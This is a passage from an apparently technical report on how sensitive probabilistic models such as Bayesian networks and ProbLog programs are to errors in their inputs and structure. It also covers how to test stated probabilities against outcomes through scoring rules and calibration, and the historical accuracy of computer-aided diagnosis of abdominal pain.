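An input can also affect one query but not another. In the Monty Hall program in *Probabilistic Logic Programming Languages*, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks door 1, and the host opens another door that doesn't hide the prize. If the prize is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and the host's preference between them is an input. According to the chapter, this input doesn't affect the overall chance of winning by switching, which is 2/3. But once the player has seen the host open door 3, the chance is 1/2 if the host always opens door 3 when there is a choice, and 1 if the host never does.

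### A limit on the change in odds

These examples follow a general pattern. In a Bayesian network, the probability of each world contains a given input at most once, as *x* or 1 − *x*. The total for the worlds that fit the evidence is therefore a linear function of *x*, and so is the total for the worlds in which the query is also true. A conditional probability divides the second total by the first:

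P(query given evidence) = (k₁x + k₂) / (k₃x + k₄)

The four constants depend on the other inputs. Computing the answer for three values of *x* is enough to determine the whole curve. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, by van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, gives an example of how uneven such a curve can be. A cancer patient has raised blood calcium but is not in a coma, and the query is whether the patient has a brain tumour. The input is the probability that raised calcium leads to a coma in a patient without a tumour. At its original value of 0.80, the probability of a tumour is 12.5%. Lowering the input to 0.65 reduces the answer to about 8%, while raising it to 0.95 gives 36%.

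Chan and Darwiche proved that, in any network, if the odds of one true-or-false input change by some factor, the odds of any query, given any evidence, change by at most the same factor. In the alarm example, raising the prior from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies its odds by 10.1 and the posterior odds by the same factor, the most the theorem allows. In the news example, raising the feed's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies its odds by 2.25 but the claim's odds by only 1.98.

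The theorem shows which inputs need precision. Suppose a query has probability 0.60 and an error of up to 0.05 is acceptable. An input of 0.5 can rise to 0.55 without breaking this limit, whatever the rest of the network contains, but an input of 0.01 is guaranteed to stay within it only up to about 0.012. Queries with probabilities near 0 or 1 can tolerate larger input changes, because a large change in their odds makes only a small difference to the probability. However, this is true only when the error is measured as an absolute change. An increase of 0.0001 hardly matters for the probability of a late delivery, but it would make a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe about a hundred times larger.

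When several inputs change, one can compare the two distributions world by world. For each world, divide its new probability by its old one. The Chan–Darwiche distance is the logarithm of the largest of these ratios minus the logarithm of the smallest:

D = ln max(P′(w)/P(w)) − ln min(P′(w)/P(w))

The odds of any query, given any evidence, then change by at most a factor of e<sup>D</sup>. Suppose all three inputs in the news example fall by 0.1. The world in which all three facts are false becomes four times as probable, rising from 0.006 to 0.024. The world in which all three are true falls to two-thirds of its old probability, from 0.504 to 0.336. These are the largest and smallest ratios, so the odds can change by at most a factor of 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6. That would allow the claim's probability to fall from 0.776 to 0.37, but it actually falls to 0.644. The bound is loose because it has to cover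 every query.

The distance is infinite if a world changes from impossible to possible, or vice versa. Every ProbLog rule without stated exceptions makes some worlds impossible, so no bound of this kind covers the discovery of an exception.

### Experiments on precision

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, found that real models for medical diagnosis needed very little precision in their input probabilities. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) give the details in a companion paper first presented in 1996, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* They took three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and added random noise to the logarithm of the odds of each input. At the lowest of three noise levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the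 odds by ten, which turns 0.80 into 0.98 or 0.29. They ran the three original networks and 270 noisy versions on simulated patients, for 291,200 runs in all.

The measure was the average probability that a network assigned to the truth about whether a patient had a disease. Noise lowered this average only modestly. Errors in the probability that a disease causes a symptom lowered it more than errors in the prior probabilities of diseases or in the chance that a symptom has some other cause.

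However, the average score can stay the same or even rise when the reported probabilities become less accurate. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 0.7 in a certain group of patients. A system that always reports 0.7 has an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A system that reports 1.0 for a random half of these patients and 0.4 for the other half gets the same score. A system that always reports 1.0 scores higher, at 0.70. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can give noisy networks higher scores for departing from the correct probabilities. They also warn that prediction may be more sensitive to errors than diagnosis. Many of the correct probabilities in their study were close to 0 or 1, where Chan and Darwiche's theorem suggests that absolute changes would be small.

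Later experiments used other measures. *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* (Kipersztok and Wang, 2001) tested three networks that diagnose faults in aircraft systems and found some of them more sensitive than earlier work had suggested. It recommended checking whether the order of the most probable causes changes. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Onisko and Druzdzel, 2024) repeated the original experiment on Hepar II, a 70-variable network for liver disease based on 699 patient records. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose with noise, but for individual patients the noise changed which disease ranked as most probable.

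They then measured how often the top diagnosis was correct, using Hepar II and seven models learned from public medical data. Noise reduced accuracy in all eight, but the loss was small when a typical error changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.6. An error of that size would move a probability of 0.80 to 0.86 or 0.72. Accuracy suffered least when errors made the inputs too extreme and most when they made them too moderate.

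Rounding had a different effect. Onisko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, rounded all 2,139 inputs of Hepar II to coarser and coarser scales. They did this once with the zeros that rounding produced and once with a tiny positive number in place of each new zero:

| Inputs rounded to the nearest | Correct diagnoses, zeros kept | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
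|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0.2 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

A probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so rounding a single input to zero can exclude the right diagnosis. Once the zeros were replaced, even a model whose inputs were all close to 0 or 1 kept most of its accuracy.

These results are reassuring for a system that only has to rank diagnoses. They are much less reassuring for a claim of "78% likely", because a ranking can be right even when every probability is wrong. In particular, the finding that extreme inputs are fairly harmless doesn't apply to such claims. Language models tend to avoid mid-range probabilities, which could turn a justified 78% into 95% while still ranking the best option first.

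### Weights and the number of individuals

In Markov logic, changing the number of individuals can have the same effect as changing an input. Suppose the only formula is "Q and R(x)" with weight ln 2, where Q means that a news agency is reliable and R(x) means that reporter *x* uses it. Each true instance of the formula doubles the weight of a world. If the agency is reliable, each reporter contributes 2 for using it and 1 for not using it, a total of 3. If it isn't reliable, the formula is false in either case and each reporter contributes 1 + 1 = 2. With *n* reporters, the probability of Q is therefore

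3<sup>n</sup> / (3<sup>n</sup> + 2<sup>n</sup>)

The probability of Q is 0.6 with one reporter and 0.983 with ten, although the larger model adds only names and no information about any reporter. The probability that a particular reporter uses the agency also changes, from 0.600 to 0.664. A weight of ln 2 therefore has no fixed meaning until the author states how many individuals there are. To keep Q at 0.6 with ten reporters, the weight would have to be about 0.08 instead of ln 2, which is about 0.69.

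David Poole and colleagues analysed such effects of population size in 2014. There are several ways to reduce them. Dominik Jain and colleagues proposed in 2010 that weights should be functions of the number of individuals, learned from data sets of different sizes. Happy Mittal and colleagues suggested in 2019 scaling a formula's weight down according to the number of instances that share a statement. In this example, that means dividing the weight by the number of reporters:

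| Reporters | P(Q) with weight ln 2 | P(Q) with weight ln 2 divided by the number of reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.587 |
| 100 | more than 0.999999 | 0.586 |

Scaling makes the probability only nearly constant. In 2018, Manfred Jaeger and Oliver Schulte studied a stricter solution called projective models, in which adding individuals never changes the probabilities of statements about the existing ones. A Markov logic model is always projective when all the statements within each formula are about the same individuals. "Q and R(x)" doesn't meet this condition because R(x) is about x, while Q isn't about any individual.

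In ProbLog, a sufficient condition is that a rule's conditions mention no individual that is missing from its conclusion. This excludes useful rules such as "the claim holds if any reporter confirms it". If each reporter independently confirms a claim with probability 0.1, that rule gives the claim a probability of 0.10 with one reporter and 0.65 with ten. The answer changes here too, but the input is still the chance that a particular reporter confirms the claim. An author can therefore estimate that chance from one reporter's record and use it for any number of similar, independent reporters.

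### Errors of structure

All these methods vary the numbers but keep the statements and rules fixed. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability one in a million, and doubling all three inputs raises this to eight in a million. But if there is also a 0.001 probability of a power cut that disables all three, the probability of a joint failure is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the original figure. Each safeguard's own failure rate rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, so the problem would be hard to detect from their separate records. Taking a derivative won't expose it either, because the model has no input for the power cut. Treating each news report as if it had its own feed is the same kind of error.

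Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, damaged eight medical networks by removing variables, removing arrows or reversing arrows, then refitted the inputs to the data. They scored how well each network separated patients in the most common diagnostic class from the others, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. For a network that interprets fetal heart recordings, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 after they removed the most informative 20% of variables, and to 0.64 after 40%. Most of the networks tolerated the loss of about 10% of their variables or 20% of their arrows. Reversing arrows did little harm, because refitting can largely restore the same distribution.

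Onisko and Druzdzel conclude that structure matters more than the precision of the inputs. This is plausible, but their papers on the two kinds of error use different measures, and there is no common scale for comparing a missing variable with a wrong number. Refitting also improved the damaged networks, and an AI system that writes a model from elicited probabilities has no data to refit with. Pradhan and colleagues, however, found only a modest loss when they tested their networks on patients with diseases that the networks didn't include. None of these experiments specifically tested for a missing common cause.

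Data can't always determine a network's structure. Some methods learn the structure by asking which variables are independent given others. Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma (2026) proved in *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle* that if even one answer may be wrong, no method of this kind can always identify the structure of a Bayesian network. The structure of a Markov network, whose links have no direction, can be identifiable despite many errors if few separate paths connect any two variables.

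An author who suspects a particular structural error can add its probability as an input, although this only covers errors that somebody has thought of. In the news example, let *s* be the probability that both reports use the same feed. The answer is then 0.776*s* + 0.877(1 − *s*), which is between 0.776 and 0.826 if *s* is at least 0.5.

### Credal networks

An author who can't justify a single number can give a range. A credal network is a Bayesian network whose inputs are intervals or other sets of probabilities, and its answer is the range of probabilities those inputs allow. The usual version keeps the original network's independence assumptions. The linear-programming bounds described earlier instead keep exact inputs and drop the independence assumptions.

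Suppose the feed's reliability is between 0.7 and 0.9, the first report's between 0.8 and 0.95, and the second's between 0.5 and 0.9. Raising any of them raises the probability of the claim, so the three lowest values give its minimum, 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63, and the three highest give its maximum, 0.9 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.8955. The same method works for every ProbLog program without "not", as long as the query has no evidence attached. Two passes through a certified circuit, one for each end, give the exact range.

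Putting intervals into the circuit and calculating with them at each step gives a valid but wider range, from 0.578 to 0.9. The range is wider because the first report appears twice in the circuit, as r1 and as "not r1", and the calculation treats it as unreliable in one place and reliable in the other.

With exceptions or evidence, raising an input can push the answer either way. The answer's highest and lowest values still occur when every input is at one end or the other of its interval, but 30 intervals have more than a billion such combinations. Cassio de Campos, Fabio Cozman and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that finding these extremes is harder than ordinary inference. Even a machine that could count worlds instantly would still need an NP-type search through the combinations. In 1998, Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published a fast exact method for networks in which every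 variable has two values and at most one path connects any two variables. Denis Mauá and colleagues proved in 2014 that the problem becomes NP-hard even for trees if a single variable has three values.

A certificate that the probability can't be lower may therefore require a long proof, as with the linear-programming bounds, unless the program is of the simple kind without exceptions or evidence.

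The other risk is that the answer is a range too wide to use. In the alarm example, a prior between 0.001 and 0.01 gives a posterior between 0.09 and 0.50. If the likelihood ratio is also uncertain, between 30 and 300, the posterior range widens to between 0.03 and 0.75. Someone who claims to know nothing and gives the prior as anything from 0 to 1 will get a posterior from 0 to 1, however strong the evidence, unless the evidence rules out one possibility completely.

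Learning something can even widen the range. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a separate statement could have any probability from 0 to 1. A reliable witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true. The probability of heads was 0.5 before the report, but afterwards it equals the probability of the statement, so it could also be anything from 0 to 1.

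Sampling usually gives a narrower result. Van der Gaag and colleagues describe how to draw every input at random from a distribution around its stated value, compute the answer, and repeat this many times. The resulting distribution of answers reflects changes in all the inputs at once. However, whoever runs the analysis must choose the input distributions, which is difficult for inputs near 0 or 1. A bell curve around 0.01 includes negative values, and discarding them biases the input upwards. Sampling is also a poor guide to the worst case, since it rarely draws extreme values for all the inputs together.

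### What a sensitivity report should contain

A certificate for 0.776 would be more useful with a table such as this one, which uses the intervals above:

| Input | Stated value | Range | Derivative | Answer if only this input varies | Value at which the claim falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0.80 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.97 | 0.679–0.873 | 0.515 |
| First report | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.24 | 0.752–0.788 | none |
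| Second report | 0.70 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.08 | 0.760–0.792 | none |
| All three together | | | | 0.630–0.896 | |

The last column matters most to a manager who acts on anything above 50%. The feed's reliability would have to be below 0.515 to change the decision, and no error in a single report could change it. A combination of changes to the inputs might alter a decision even when no single change can. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) shows how to find the combination that would do this while changing the probability distribution least.

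The report should also include:

- the source of each input, with the records behind it or, for an elicited probability, the exact question and the answers from repeated attempts
- every input close to 0 or 1 and every rule without exceptions, since these are where small errors can do the most damage
- the answer under other plausible structures, such as separate feeds, with a certificate for each
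- the number of individuals, if the model uses weights or rules that range over them
- the answer under another semantics, if the choice is debatable; Tammet treats running the same knowledge base under two semantics as a sensitivity comparison

Software can produce much of this. SamIam finds the input changes that would alter a conclusion, and *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2023) describes a package that also tests a network's assumptions and its fit to data. A recipient with a certified circuit can recompute every figure in the table except the stated values and their ranges. A producer that wants to appear certain can state narrow ranges, so the recipient should also run the calculation with their own ranges.

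## Testing stated probabilities against what happens

A recipient can also test a source without looking at its calculations, by recording its stated probabilities before the events and comparing them with the outcomes. This works equally well for a certified ProbLog program, a chatbot or a person.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A claim of 78% receives a penalty of 0.22² = 0.048 if the event happens and 0.78² = 0.608 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the penalties for the same claim are 0.25 and 1.51 respectively. A source's overall score is its average penalty, so lower is better.

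Suppose a source believes that an event has a probability of 78%. By its own lights, these are the penalties it should expect for four possible reports:

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.204 | 0.600 | 0.444 |
| 78% | 0.172 | 0.527 | 0.343 |
| 95% | 0.201 | 0.699 | 0.248 |
| 100% | 0.220 | infinite | 0.220 |

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability always minimises the expected penalty. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper, but the absolute difference isn't, because the source does best by exaggerating to 100%. The experiments on noisy medical networks described earlier used a measure equivalent to the absolute difference, the average probability assigned to the truth.

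The two proper rules differ most for extreme claims. The Brier score penalizes a confident mistake by at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A source that gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success can offset.

Every decision problem also defines a proper rule, in which the penalty is the loss from taking the action that is best according to the forecast. Foster and Hart prove that if a source's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper rule. So if the possible losses are bounded, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts couldn't have done noticeably better in the long run by reading each stated probability as some other number.

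### Calibrated and useless

A calibrated source can still be uninformative. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example in which it rains every other day:

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Both scores are computed by grouping the days by forecast. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain in its group. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, so it is low when a forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. The two add up to the Brier score. The forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The one who alternates between 75% and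 25% is miscalibrated but far more useful, because a listener soon learns that 75% means rain.

A recipient can correct miscalibration without the source's cooperation. Foster and Hart replace each rain forecast with how often it rained on earlier days with the same forecast. They prove that, in the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the source's calibration score, whatever the weather. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. A reader with that record could have treated their next 65% as 15%. Such a correction cannot supply the information missing from the forecasts of a source that always gives 50%.

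### How many claims a test needs

Suppose a source gives a probability of 1% to each of many independent events, and a sceptic suspects that the true rate is 2%. Among 100 events, about one is expected to happen if the source is right and two if the sceptic is, but even at the higher rate there is a 13% chance that none will. Among 1,500 events, the expected numbers are 15 and 30. If the sceptic rejects the source's figure whenever 22 or more happen, the chance of rejecting it when it is right is about 5%, as is the chance of accepting it when the true rate is 2%. Distinguishing 78% from 68% with the same reliability takes only about 210 events.

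Testing a small probability depends on seeing enough events, so smaller probabilities require more claims. Telling one in a million from two in a million takes about 15 million resolved claims. Showing only that a rate is not above some limit is easier. If the event never occurs in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. For a limit of one in a million, that still takes three million cases without an event, or 250,000 years for a company that assesses one AI model a month.

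Scoring rules don't solve this problem. If the true risk of an event is one in a thousand and a source claims one in a million, there is a 90% chance that the event never occurs in 100 cases. When it doesn't occur, the source gets a better score than one that states the true risk, under both the Brier and the logarithmic rule.

These numbers also hold only if the events are independent. If 1,500 deliveries go through the same port, one strike can delay hundreds of them, so the record provides much less evidence than 1,500 independent deliveries would.

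A formal proof can include the comparison between a stated probability and an observed frequency. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) describes a logic with rules for deriving that a process is trustworthy. The observed frequency must fall within a confidence interval that depends on the number of trials. For 100 tosses of a supposedly fair coin, a 95% interval runs from about 40 to 60 heads, so a coin that lands heads 30 times would fail. A program could check such a derivation like any other proof.

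### Passing a test without knowledge

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any infinite selection of days, provided that the decision to include a day doesn't depend on its outcome. Even if the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median on 80% of days so far, the forecaster must still give a 50% probability to its exceeding tomorrow's median and attribute the past excess to chance.

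Dawid found this troubling, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and concluded that they should revise their probabilities when the record contradicts them, even though doing so is incoherent. Joseph Kadane replied in a comment that nobody could specify in advance how they would respond to every possible future. But a program can do this for the statements in its model, so Dawid's theorem applies to a probabilistic program that updates on each outcome. Such a program assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, but this is not evidence that it actually is.

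An outside test of calibration has a different weakness, which is that a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who randomises can avoid this. Their 2011 survey explains why:

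1. Suppose Nature first had to announce the probabilities with which it would choose each day's weather. The forecaster could then compute the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percentage point. Over enough days, these forecasts would be calibrated to within about one point.
2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference in such a game which side commits itself first, provided that both may randomise.
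3. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that achieves the same expected calibration against any weather, without knowing anything about it.

Stricter versions of the test check calibration on selected days. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall and on even and odd days separately, but it fails on days that follow two dry days, because those days are always wet. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can simultaneously pass the tests for all selection rules that a computer can carry out.

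Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days using only the forecasts and the outcomes. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, whatever those probabilities are, then some randomized strategy that uses no knowledge of the weather also has at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes. Shmaya later showed that this holds without the time limit. Keeping the choice of test secret doesn't prevent it either, because a random choice among tests that meet this condition is itself a test that meets it.

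Setting a pass mark for the Brier score doesn't get around the theorem. If the chance of rain is 50% every day, a forecaster who knows this and reports it scores 0.25, and would fail any test that required a lower score. Because the tester doesn't know the best achievable score, scoring rules can rank forecasters but can't validate one on its own.

### Limiting the forecaster

The theorem guarantees that a strategy exists, but not that anyone can carry it out. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a fast test that exploits this. The tester reads the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a list of possible factors, such as 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. A forecaster fails if the list is the correct factorisation but, once the number was known, the forecasts gave that list a probability below, say, 5%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely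 fails, since events with probabilities below 5% rarely happen.

An ignorant forecaster has to pass the test on every sequence, including those that give the factors of an enormous number. Its forecasts must then give the correct factors at least a 5% chance, so anyone could find them by sampling from the forecasts a few dozen times. No known algorithm can factor such numbers quickly on existing computers. Fortnow and Vohra also used the kind of interactive proof described earlier to build a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving PSPACE-hard problems. Both tests need outcomes that encode answers to computational problems, so they would not work for forecasts about deliveries or news. An ordinary calibration test does not screen out ignorant forecasters, because very simple algorithms can pass it.

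Another approach requires the forecaster to give a whole theory in advance, including the forecasts it would make if events took a different course. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test of this kind that passes the true theory with probability one and that no random strategy can pass on every sequence. A forecaster could supply such a theory as a written probabilistic program, but not as a list of past answers. The basic test needs an infinite record. Another version can reject a theory after finitely many days, but an ignorant forecaster may avoid rejection for an extremely long time.

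Comparing rival forecasters is more practical. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired reliability, within a fixed time. Such a test can compare the likelihoods, meaning the probabilities that each source gave to the actual outcomes. Suppose each claim has a 78% chance of being true, and one source says 78% while the other says 60%. Their expected logarithmic scores differ by 0.073 per claim. After 63 independent claims, the first source will typically have given the actual outcomes about 100 times the probability that the second gave them.

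Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when the others made particular forecasts. For example, if one forecaster says 70% whenever another says 30%, at most one of them can be right about those occasions. An informed forecaster passes whatever the others do, and uninformed ones fail for all but a small class of true distributions. Even when no forecaster is informed, several uninformed ones can't all manipulate a similar test at once, but that test also fails some informed forecasters.

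### Good relative to a set of tests

Since no record can reveal the true probabilities, one can instead ask which tests a set of stated probabilities would survive. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, make this precise. An auditor receives a case, such as a past order, together with an outcome. The outcome is either what actually happened or the result of a simulated coin toss weighted by the stated probability. The probabilities are outcome indistinguishable, relative to a set of tests, if every test *A* in the set satisfies

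|P(*A* accepts a real outcome) − P(*A* accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

Suppose a source gives every order a 78% chance of arriving on time. Half the orders are domestic, and 95% of them arrive on time. The other half are foreign, and 61% of them do. The source is calibrated overall, but it can still fail a test that accepts when the order is foreign and on time. That test accepts 0.5 × 0.61 = 30.5% of the real cases and 0.5 × 0.78 = 39% of the simulated ones, so the source fails for any ε below 0.085.

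The definition has four levels, depending on what the auditor can use:

- the cases and outcomes only
- the stated probability for each case as well
- answers to the auditor's own queries about other cases
- the code that produces the probabilities

The second level is essentially multi-calibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Predictors that meet it don't have to be much more complex than the tests. The upper two levels are harder to satisfy. If randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in PSPACE, there are cases where no polynomial-time predictor can pass even a modest collection of fast tests. Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk-prediction software should at least be able to query it. A producer that supplies a written program with its claim gives the recipient access at all four levels.

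Probabilities can pass these tests and still be wrong. Suppose a hidden rule determines every outcome, half the outcomes are positive, and no fast algorithm can predict them better than chance. A forecast of 50% for every case then passes every fast test, although each true probability is 0% or 100%. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce a model whose errors no efficient inspection could detect.

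### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee without a model of how outcomes arise. Suppose a factory uses a program to predict delivery dates and knows the program's errors on 99 past orders that were not used to build it. The factory sorts these errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is two days. For the next order, it states a range from two days before the predicted date to two days after.

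The guarantee requires the 100 orders, including the new one, to be exchangeable, which means that every sequence of them is equally probable. When all the errors are sorted by size, the new one is then equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. The delivery falls within the range if its error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%, or more if there are ties. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the prediction program is, but an inaccurate program will produce wide ranges.

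A recipient with the records can recompute the range. Kekatos and colleagues include conformal prediction in their survey as a boundary case among methods that produce checkable evidence. But the 90% is an average over possible sets of past orders and over new orders. If 80% of orders are domestic, and the range contains the actual date for every domestic order but only half of the foreign ones, the average is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, although the relevant figure for a foreign order is 50%. A port strike that affects only new orders breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies.

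### Single events and reference classes

The same difficulty arises whenever someone uses frequencies to judge a single claim. A reference class is the group of cases whose frequency one applies to the case being judged. The part due on Friday might be grouped with all the factory's orders, 78% of which arrive on time, with its foreign orders, 61% of which arrive on time, or with foreign orders placed just before a holiday, two out of three of which arrived on time. All three figures can be correct. The orders in a narrower class resemble this one more closely, but there are fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only this order, so its frequency will be 0% or 100%.

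One response is to define the true probability as the frequency among cases that are identical in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that anyone could select such cases in practice or that forecasters would agree on which ones to select. Dwork and colleagues note that the definition works when a predictor sorts people into a few broad types, but fails when its data make every individual unique. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and argues that long-run frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any one event. On this view, calibration is a property of a source's whole body of opinion.

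A source can also improve its apparent record by adding easy claims to the class being tested. Suppose it gives 99% to 100 difficult claims, of which only 90 come true, and to 900 trivial claims, which all come true. Then 990 of its 1,000 claims are correct, and its calibration looks perfect. The recipient should therefore decide which claims to count before the outcomes are known, and test difficult claims separately.

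### Using records and certificates together

A source's record over many claims can reveal a problem, and valid certificates help locate it because each one shows that a particular calculation is correct. Suppose a producer makes 200 certified claims with stated probabilities of about 78%, using programs like the news example, and only 60% of them come true. If the certificates are valid, the calculations are correct, so the fault must lie in the inputs, the rules or the translation. The recipient can then check the inputs separately. If the feed turns out to be accurate 62% of the time instead of 80%, that alone explains the result, since 0.62 × 0.97 = 0.60.

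A written model can also make part of a very small probability testable. In the earlier example, three safeguards each failed with probability 0.01, so if they were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. Testing that joint rate directly would take millions of trials, but about 1,500 trials of each safeguard are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. A certificate can then cover the calculation that combines the three measured rates.

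The assumption that two safeguards fail independently has to be tested separately. If the safeguards are independent, 10,000 trials of both together should produce about one double failure. With the one-in-a-thousand power cut from that example, there should be about eleven. The trials would reveal this common cause only if they were run in conditions where the power could fail.

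## The track record of explicit probabilistic models

Researchers have scored explicit probabilistic models against outcomes and experts since the early 1970s. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where an operation or a later test often shows whether the diagnosis was right. The studies tested the input numbers, independence assumptions and vocabulary, all of which a certificate assumes are sound. But the systems are old, and their scores don't show how well current AI systems can diagnose.

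### Abdominal pain

In 1971, Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds tested a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain. It started with how common each of seven conditions was and used Bayes' theorem to update these figures for each symptom, treating symptoms as independent given the condition. The frequencies came from earlier patients' records. For 304 new patients, the group entered the findings of the registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, and later compared the program's most probable diagnosis with the final one.

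The program was right for 91.8% of patients, and the most senior doctor on each case was right for 79.6%. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients whose pain had no apparent cause. The senior doctors recognised 75 and made that mistake with 27 patients.

The group also tried replacing the recorded frequencies with clinicians' estimates. According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, this made the program significantly less accurate. Doctors' estimates can be far off. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors estimated the probability of breast cancer in a patient before any test. Their median answer was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%. If a test result is ten times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, a doctor who starts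 from 10% should conclude that the probability of disease is 53%, while one who starts from 0.2% should conclude that it is 2%.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports on a much larger trial that followed the Leeds study, with 16,737 patients at eight centres. Before the centres introduced the program, the first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time, and afterwards 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Mortality fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program's top diagnosis was right in only 68.2% of the cases in which doctors used the program and the final diagnosis was known.

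Results elsewhere were mixed. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports tests of the program and an amended version at three Scottish hospitals. Both were less accurate than the clinicians, and Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, got better results with a simple Bayesian model and data from Edinburgh.

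| Test | Cases run through the program | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Adams and colleagues | 5,739 | 68.2% | 45.6% before the program arrived, 65.3% after |
| Sutton | 6,962 | 48–59% (original), 56–62% (amended) | 65% |
| CLRC | 6,387 | 74% | 61% (junior doctors), 65% (registrars), 76% (consultants) |

Several things could explain why the Leeds result did not carry over. Adams and colleagues note that junior doctors examined the patients in their trial, while registrars did in Leeds. Hasman adds that hospitals interpreted the same medical terms differently, and that different referral practices changed how common each condition was among their patients. In each case, the program can apply Bayes' theorem correctly to numbers that describe a different hospital.

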